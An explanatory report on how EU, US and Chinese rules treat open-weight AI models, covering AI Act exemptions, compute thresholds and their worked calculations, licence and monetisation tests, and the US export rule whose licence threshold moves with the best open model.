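# Lighter regulation for open-weight AI models: the rules, the arguments and the effects on developers

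## What open weights are and how a legal threshold can depend on them

Developers release large AI models in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's help. Governments have begun to regulate the most capable models, and under some of their rules a developer who publishes weights may have fewer duties than one who keeps them private, or none at all. Under one American rule, a company that publishes its weights could also free its competitors from a duty.

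The dispute over such rules intensified in July 2026. News that US officials had considered limits on Chinese open-weight models prompted an industry letter on 24 July defending open weights. Three days later, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as Park reports in *Amodei Draws the Post-K3 Policy Line*.

### Weights and what a download hands over

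A language model turns input text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers that determine how much each intermediate result counts. Before training, the output is meaningless. Training feeds the model large amounts of data and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the output. The result is a file of weights. Together with the model's architecture (the arrangement of the operations) and a little code to run it, this file makes a working model.

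The weights are also the hard part to reproduce. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule, points out that developers often document their architectures publicly and that others can reverse-engineer them. Training new weights for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more, and anyone who downloads existing weights avoids that work.

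In its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes what recipients can do once they have the weights. They can run the model on their own or rented machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send its data to the developer. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the original training neglected. Without any new data, they can store the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run, remove some of the weights, or merge several models. All this takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. Recipients can also inspect the weights directly, which some research on how models work internally depends on.

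Anyone who downloads the weights can also pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where anyone could stop the distribution. Size does limit who can run a model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory can hold, so most people who want to run a model like that must rent space in a data centre. NTIA notes that this affects how well takedown requests could work against the largest models.

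*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer has when it hosts a model: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, spotting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down. The developer loses these controls over any copy that someone has downloaded. It also cannot recall a flawed version. It can publish a corrected one, but users of the old weights have to choose to switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

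Nobody seriously disputes these facts. Microsoft's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. Hosting a closed model does not guarantee control either. Users get past safeguards with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaking), and some researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. NTIA nonetheless judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

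The more awkward consequence of open weights for lawmakers may be that control is split among several parties. With a closed model, one company usually trains, hosts and updates the model. With open weights, as Buytaert (2026) describes in *Responsibility follows control*, one organisation trains and releases the model, a host such as the website Hugging Face distributes it, a modifier fine-tunes it, and a product builder connects the result to data and tools. A legal duty on "the developer" may then concern something that only the host or the product builder can see.

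### Closed, open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of the licence or what else the developer publishes. The developer of a closed model does not release the weights. "Open-source" implies more than downloadable weights, though company announcements and news reports often use the term for any open-weight model.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. The definition requires terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

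Most publicly released frontier models fall short of that, as Tse and colleagues observe, because their developers withhold the datasets and the training pipeline. An organisation with only the weights can keep fine-tuning the model, but it cannot rebuild it with a different mix of data or a different training objective. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that such an organisation reaches a dead end if the original developer stops publishing new versions.

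Between keeping weights private and releasing them without restrictions, a developer can give them to vetted researchers only, release components in stages, or publish them under a licence that forbids certain uses. Any rule that favours openness therefore has to define how open a model must be to qualify. Lawmakers have given different answers, so the same model can count as open in one jurisdiction but not in another. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, contrast the EU's AI Act, which denies its open-source exemption to models that the developer monetises, with Singapore's framework for generative AI, which expects an open-source developer to supply everything needed to retrain the model from scratch. They also cite an American bill that mentions open-source models without defining them.

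### Why laws use thresholds, and how to estimate training compute

Testing and documenting a model costs money, and most models are too weak to justify the expense. Lawmakers therefore look for a threshold to separate the few models they worry about from the rest. They could base it on capability, company size or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

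Capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but it can be tested only once a model has been trained. Compute is known earlier, because developers of advanced models set a compute budget before training starts, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes in calling compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission acknowledges that the proxy is imperfect, as does *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which attributes the popularity of compute thresholds to how easily they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls this function an "initial filter". On that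 reading, a model above the threshold gets a closer look, but exceeding the threshold does not prove that the model is dangerous.

For a large dense language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The 6 comes from counting operations. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about four more.

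Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is below 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and imposes its heaviest duties. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which would not be enough to put this model over the threshold. Training the same 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion tokens would bring it to 10^25 FLOP.

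A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on more data, as the Commission's own examples show. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Only the smaller model exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative threshold for counting as a general-purpose AI model at all.

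The formula overestimates training compute if it uses the total parameter count of a "mixture of experts" model, because only some of the weights are used for each token. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieved. Outsiders have more difficulty estimating compute, because they can find the number of parameters from the downloaded weights but not the number of training tokens.

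Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer need not count the compute used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can stay under a compute threshold and still perform like models well above it.

### Four ways a rule can respond to openness

Once a law has a threshold, lawmakers must decide what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Existing and proposed rules follow four patterns, and some follow more than one.

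- The rule drops some duties for open models up to a ceiling. The EU's AI Act frees developers of qualifying open-source models from certain documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.
- The rule exempts open models entirely. In August 2026 the White House reportedly left American open-weight models out of its voluntary review of new frontier models, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.
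- Published models raise the threshold for closed ones. The American export rule of January 2025 required a licence to export closed weights trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but not if the best published model was more capable.
- The rule has the same words for both, and some duties fall harder on open developers. Above the EU's ceiling every developer must report serious incidents, and a developer who has given the weights away has no usage records in which to find them.

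The export rule uses a moving threshold, the least familiar of these patterns. If the best open-weight model performs at a level that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to reach, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP needs no licence, even though it is over the original threshold and may have needed one until the open-weight model came out. The Bureau reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal weights weaker than those available for free.

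A fixed compute ceiling becomes stricter over time. The compute used to train leading models has grown severalfold a year, so the ceiling catches more open models and the exemption beneath it covers less of the frontier. A lawmaker who sets the number once may therefore end up with a policy quite different from the one intended. A moving threshold instead loosens each time someone publishes a stronger model.

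### Three views and the questions between them

Some participants want lighter treatment for open models. The industry letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on them, arguing that open weights widen access, increase competition and let more people find and fix flaws. It does not ask for a specific exemption, but exemptions are based on the same arguments.

Others want the same rules for open and closed models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that safety testing should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and that weaker models should be exempt whoever makes them. Testing would then show whether an open model is riskier.

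The case for stricter treatment starts from the controls that a developer loses on release. In a joint framework from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should trigger pre-release evaluation at a lower level of danger than a closed one, because no later control will make up for a mistake. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and would bar the most capable tier of systems from open release.

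Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other tools. Stricter rules for open models would prevent little harm if this added risk is small at a given level of capability, but if it is large, an exemption removes oversight from the releases that most need it.

It also matters in practice whether an open developer can meet a given duty and whether anyone can enforce it once copies are circulating. Any developer can test a model before release, but open developers mostly cannot monitor it afterwards. A restriction in one country may only shift downloads to another.

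Lawmakers often defend exemptions as a way to encourage developers to publish their weights, which assumes that developers consider legal duties when they decide what to release. A company that would have published its weights anyway gets the exemption without changing what it does, and a company that makes its money from a closed model may decide that lighter regulation isn't worth the lost sales.

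## The European Union: fewer duties for open models below a compute ceiling

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A chatbot, for example, is a system built around a language model. Both sets of rules contain exemptions for open-source releases. Linux Foundation Europe, in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, welcomes these exemptions but warns that they have limits.

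Most duties fall on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model as a free download counts as putting it on the market if this is part of a commercial activity. The duties apply wherever the developer is based. When a developer uploads weights to another company's repository, the European Commission treats the developer, not the host, as the provider.

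### Open-source systems: Article 2(12)

According to the copy of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences". It still applies to them if they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50.

High-risk uses include law enforcement, border control and recruitment. Article 5 bans practices such as certain kinds of social scoring. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot and to put a machine-readable mark on generated images, audio, video and text.

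These exceptions leave the exemption with almost no effect, because the Act imposes few duties on systems outside the three categories, whatever their licence. When the European Commission prepared its original proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For an open-source system in that group, the exemption removes little more than the Article 4 duty on providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff.

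The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, changed the scope of the exceptions without changing the wording of Article 2(12). It postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, an open-source recruitment tool legally loses its exemption but has few high-risk duties to meet.

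The Omnibus also added prohibitions to Article 5 that give open developers more to worry about. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers systems built for this purpose and also general image generators if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", producing it takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include a way to correct observed or reported misuse. It is unclear whether removing a filter from a downloaded copy counts as a significant modification. If it doesn't, an open-source licence will not protect the developer from the ban.

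Article 25(4) contains a smaller exemption. Anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and technical help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but not if the tool is a general-purpose AI model. So if a recruitment-software company downloads an open model's weights without contacting the developer, the developer would still seem to need a written agreement with the company. The Omnibus made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to fines.

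### General-purpose models: Articles 53 and 54

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model four main duties. It must:

- write technical documentation and keep it up to date, so that it can hand it to the authorities on request;
- give information to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
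- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

The two sets of documentation overlap but serve different readers. The European Commission says the technical documentation includes the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The documentation must also include the results of the developer's evaluations. Downstream providers get more practical information, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its input and output formats and what they need to integrate it. They also learn the type and origin of the data the developer used.

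A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. Under Article 54, the authorities can contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer. A representative with reason to think the developer is breaking the law must resign and inform the AI Office.

Article 53(2) exempts the developer of a qualifying open model from both documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts it from appointing a representative. The developer must still have a copyright policy, publish the training-data summary and cooperate with the authorities. Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk.

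| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Qualifying open model without systemic risk | Open or closed model with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Applies | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for downstream providers, Article 53(1)(b) | Applies | Exempt | Applies |
| Authorised representative, for developers outside the EU, Article 54 | Applies | Exempt | Applies |
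| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Training-data summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Systemic-risk duties, Articles 52 and 55 | Do not apply | Do not apply | Apply |

The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act. Recital 102 states that open models can contribute to research, innovation and growth. It also states that they "ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if the developer publishes the weights and information on the architecture and on how to use the model. This second reason supports removing the documentation duties, since documentation would add little to what the developer had already published.

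That second argument covers only part of what the exemption removes. Anyone can run a published model and measure how it behaves, but the weights do not show how the developer tested it before release, what those tests found or how much energy the training took. The technical documentation would have recorded all of this. The legislators saw the same problem with training data. According to Recital 104, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data or about how the developer complied with copyright law. The Act therefore keeps the duties covering those two subjects, but the exemption still removes the duty to document test results.

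### The ceiling: Article 51

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market. The effect can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

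Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that ceiling if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Staying below the ceiling therefore does not guarantee an open model the exemption.

Above the ceiling, developers have several duties that do not vary with the licence. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Commission considers that the duty to assess and mitigate risks begins with the main pre-training run and continues throughout the model's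 life.

The 10^25 FLOP ceiling applies to cumulative compute. Besides the main training run, developers must count fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data that they keep private, including any samples they discarded. A developer that merges the weights of several models must add up the compute used for all of them. Two separately trained models of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each would be under the ceiling, but merging them would bring the total to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

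### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it does not say how a developer should measure that. Under the indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies if it exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

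The draft set the figure at 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it tenfold after noticing that several of the smaller models it had used for reference came from academic groups and research non-profits and were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The increase arguably helped small non-commercial developers more than the open-source exemption does, because a model that isn't general-purpose has none of the duties in the table, even if its licence is restrictive.

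When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that still met the compute threshold and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. An unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

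### What a free and open-source licence means in EU law

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must give everyone the right to access, use, modify and distribute the model. If the licence omits any of these rights, the Commission does not regard it as free and open-source.

- **Access** means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify users' identity for security, provided that it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
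- **Use** means that the developer will neither charge for using the model nor enforce its intellectual property rights to restrict that use.
- **Modification** means that anyone can change the model without payment or other restrictions.
- **Distribution** means that people can pass on the original or their own version. The licence can require them to credit the developer or to share their version on comparable terms.

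The Commission names several clauses that disqualify a licence from the exemption. The licence cannot limit the model to non-commercial or research use, forbid people to redistribute it, or require a separate commercial licence for specific uses. It also cannot require an additional licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. The developer loses the exemption even if that user limit affects only a handful of very large companies.

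The Commission's guidelines first describe use as free of restrictions except those on attribution and distribution, but later allow a licence to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on using a model to design weapons would probably be allowed, but a long acceptable-use policy that also protected the developer's commercial interests might not be. The Commission gives no example of a borderline case.

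The EU requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition in this respect and in what a developer must publish. A developer can withhold its training code and the details of its data and still have an open-source model under the AI Act. It must publish the weights and enough information on the architecture and usage for others to run, change and share the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. An exempt developer therefore publishes part of what it would otherwise have had to send to downstream providers.

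A developer could also try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU from its licence. If the exclusion is clear and unequivocal, the Commission does not treat that developer as the provider when another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU. The company selling the system becomes the model's provider instead. It would probably be unable to claim the open-source exemption, because the licence denies access and use to a whole region. It would then have to meet a provider's duties for a model it had no part in training.

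### What counts as monetisation

Recital 103 also requires that the developer not monetise the model, a condition that most definitions of open source do not contain. Read literally, this could rule out almost every commercial developer, since companies generally publish weights hoping to earn money somehow. The Commission reads it more narrowly and asks whether people have to pay or give something else in return to access, use, modify or distribute the model.

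It considers each of the following to be monetisation:

- a dual licence, under which academics use the model for free and businesses pay;
- compulsory purchases of support, training or maintenance;
- paid technical services without which the model would not work or be accessible;
- hosting the model exclusively on the developer's own platform and charging for access or showing paid advertisements;
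- making access or use conditional on collecting personal data, unless the developer needs the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it.

The Commission lets a developer keep the exemption while selling optional services, such as support, plug-ins or a premium version with more advanced features, as long as the free version remains fully usable. So a company could publish a model's weights, charge for a hosted version and keep the exemption, because customers can instead download the weights and run them elsewhere. The Commission also disregards transactions between microenterprises.

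The condition thus mostly affects developers who keep some control over who may use the model and on what terms. A company can still give away one model to attract customers for a stronger closed one.

### Three models and a change of licence

Three invented models show how the thresholds and licence conditions apply together. Each model generates text, has a dense architecture and comes with a qualifying licence, free weights and the required information.

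Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a little under 10^23, so the Commission would normally not consider the model a general-purpose AI model. Its developer would then have none of the duties in the table and would need no exemption. Training it on 2.4 trillion tokens would take just over 10^23 FLOP, and the developer would have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary.

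The second model has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so training it takes the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP worked out earlier. It is a general-purpose AI model below the ceiling, so the exemption applies in full. Its developer must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, but does not have to write either set of documentation or appoint a representative.

Training a 400-billion-parameter model on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer has every duty in the right-hand column of the table, as it would if it kept the weights private.

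Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model changes its licence to allow only non-commercial use. Anyone can still download the weights, so the model is still open-weight, but it no longer counts as open-source under EU rules. The developer must now write the technical documentation and supply information to downstream providers. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The systemic-risk duties still do not apply, because the training compute has not changed. If the developer also offered businesses a paid licence, the model would fail the monetisation condition too.

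The same change would not affect the duties on the other two models, because the smallest has none and the largest already has them all. Article 53(2) therefore matters only for models between about 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, apart from the exceptions and designations described above. Within that range, it saves a developer some paperwork and the cost of a representative.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

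Open weights make a model easier to modify, but the Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider. The Commission considers that this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

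For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

Whether a modifier counts as a provider can change if it does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. It must then compare its own compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. For example, training the 70-billion-parameter model on an extra 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the original training compute, so a company that knows the original figure does not become a provider, but one that can neither find nor estimate it does, because its own compute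 exceeds the substitute threshold.

Modifiers therefore depend on what the original developer chooses to disclose. Even a developer without an exemption only has to record its compute in the documentation for authorities, which modifiers do not see.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. It can presumably claim the open-source exemption if it releases its version on qualifying terms. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

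Regulators worry about people fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards, but this normally takes far less compute than the indicative threshold of a third of the original. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the change had significantly altered the systemic risk. It would then be applying evaluation and reporting duties to someone who may be an anonymous user of a model repository.

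### Contesting the systemic-risk presumption

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and many should be able to notify it at that point. In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

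The developer can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer must supply the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training methods. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

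If a model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission will not take it out of the category because of planned or existing mitigations, although these can count later towards the duty to mitigate risk. An open licence is not a ground for removal either.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it intends to reject the arguments, the developer can see a draft decision and respond before it becomes final. If the Commission accepts them, the systemic-risk duties end when the developer learns of the decision. A qualifying open model would then presumably regain its exemption from the documentation duties. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later designate the model on other grounds. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

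This procedure makes the fixed ceiling somewhat less rigid. The Commission does not tie "high-impact capabilities" to a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model might have been at the frontier when the legislators chose 10^25 FLOP and well behind it two years later, when its developer would have a better case for removal. The Commission would also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, in this case by a factor of 3.6. However, a developer has to make this argument separately for each model and must meet the duties in the meantime.

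The Commission can also raise or lower the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Any change would move the ceiling for every open developer.

### What changed in 2026 and how enforcement began

The Digital Omnibus did not change the exemptions for open models. None of its 43 amendments to the AI Act alters Articles 51 to 55, and the European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, contains the open-source exemption unchanged. Three days later, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still described the 10^23 FLOP test and the exemption in the terms of the 2025 guidelines. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has since expanded its guidance with an FAQ that includes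 a section on open-source models.

The Omnibus indirectly affects developers who build products on their own models. It makes the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising a system when the same company developed the system and its underlying general-purpose model. A company that publishes a model's weights and also runs a chatbot on that model will therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both. If another company builds the chatbot, a national authority will usually supervise it.

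The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information and documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that evaluations can extend to source code, which matters even for open models because a developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) warns that failing to answer a request properly can lead to a fine.

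An open developer below the ceiling can also face these powers if it has no copyright policy or has not published its training-data summary, or if its claim to the exemption fails. A developer that had wrongly relied on a licence with a user limit, for example, would have no technical documentation to give the AI Office on request. Downstream providers that wanted the missing information can bring the case to the AI Office's attention by lodging a formal complaint.

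Before August 2026 the AI Office worked mainly through "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with developers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said it would continue and perhaps intensify them once its formal powers began. Most of the relevant developers of systemic-risk models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's duties. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. Developers that haven't signed must show that they comply by different means and can expect more requests for information. In August 2026 Wilson Sonsini's lawyers found it hard to predict how the AI Office would use its new powers, and noted that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency had both called for strong enforcement.

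A developer that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, including for open models that people are still downloading. It does not have to retrain the model or make it unlearn data if that is impossible for past training or would be a disproportionate burden, but it must disclose and justify the gaps in its copyright policy and training-data summary.

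## The United States and China: exemptions in export control, testing and draft law

The EU wrote its exemptions for open models into a statute, with a compute ceiling and a test for licences. The United States has no equivalent statute. Its federal policy on open weights has come mainly from the executive branch, through an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and a voluntary testing framework that the Trump administration showed to companies in August 2026. Neither originally had a ceiling above which an open model would lose its exemption. China regulates AI services offered to the public. Its rules in force contain no exemption for open-source models, though some Chinese scholars have proposed one.

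### The export control on closed weights

Under export controls, a company needs government permission to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gives each controlled item a classification number, and its January 2025 rule created one, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. According to its official abstract (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), the rule applies this control only to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Dual-use models have both civilian and military uses.

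The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required developers to get a licence before sending closed weights trained with more than 10^26 FLOP outside the United States. It waived this requirement for recipients headquartered in the United States or a short list of allied countries. These recipients had to be located outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and had to store the weights in a facility that met the Bureau's security standards.

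Those standards required a server core without windows and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet its staff, keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through each interface to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface. For a 2.8-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, that threshold is about 180 kilobytes per second.

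The control covered copies of the weights, not use of the model. Data-centre operators that the Bureau had approved could still offer foreign customers hosted access. The licence requirement affected developers that wanted to run their models in data centres abroad or install copies on foreign customers' own machines.

The Bureau also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained outside the United States, if the data centre used advanced chips subject to US export law. This included fine-tuned and lower-precision copies. If a customer from outside the allied group rented computers from an American cloud company to train a model above the threshold, the company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights.

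None of this applied to published weights. The Bureau's security guidelines for data centres end with a clause stating that they do not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer required to guard a weights file in a windowless room in an allied country could therefore lawfully publish the same file online.

This apparent inconsistency follows from a long-standing principle of American export law, which generally does not control technology that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. Under that test, downloadable weights might not have counted as published if their licence forbade redistribution. Weights under a non-commercial licence that allowed redistribution probably would have, even though the model would fail the European Commission's test for open source.

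### How one open release could free a closed model

The licence threshold for closed models moved with the best open one. Expressed in training compute, it was

T = max(10^26 FLOP, C_open)

where C_open is the compute used to train the most compute-intensive open-weight model. The threshold is whichever of the two figures is larger.

Suppose three companies have closed models trained with 0.8, 1.5 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and no open-weight model has used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. A fourth company then publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

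| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Before the open release (T = 10^26) | After the open release (T = 2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model A | 0.8 × 10^26 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Closed model B | 1.5 × 10^26 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Closed model C | 3 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| New open model | 2 × 10^26 | Not yet published | No licence needed |

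The company with model B no longer needs a licence, although it did nothing itself. It can also stop meeting the storage conditions attached to the waiver for allies, since the weights are no longer a controlled item. In the EU, the same open release would not remove any developer's duties. The new model would be at 20 times the AI Act's ceiling, so its developer would have every systemic-risk duty, as would the developers of models B and C.

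The formula uses compute as a measure of capability. In its reasoning, however, the Bureau compared how powerful the models were, which suggests a looser reading of C_open as the compute that a model normally needs to match the best open one. The two readings give different results when a developer trains an open model unusually efficiently, for example by distillation. Suppose such a model took only 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP but performed like closed models trained with 2 × 10^26. Model B would still need a licence if actual compute counted, because the threshold would stay at 10^26, but it would not need one under the looser reading. That reading fits the purpose of the exception better, but somebody would have to judge which models perform alike.

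### The Commerce Department's reasons

The Bureau presented the whole rule as necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. It exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks. That judgement concerned the open models of early 2025, so the Bureau could still change its mind about stronger ones. The largest well-documented open model then was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Bureau was therefore exempting open models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP when, as far as anyone knew, none existed yet.

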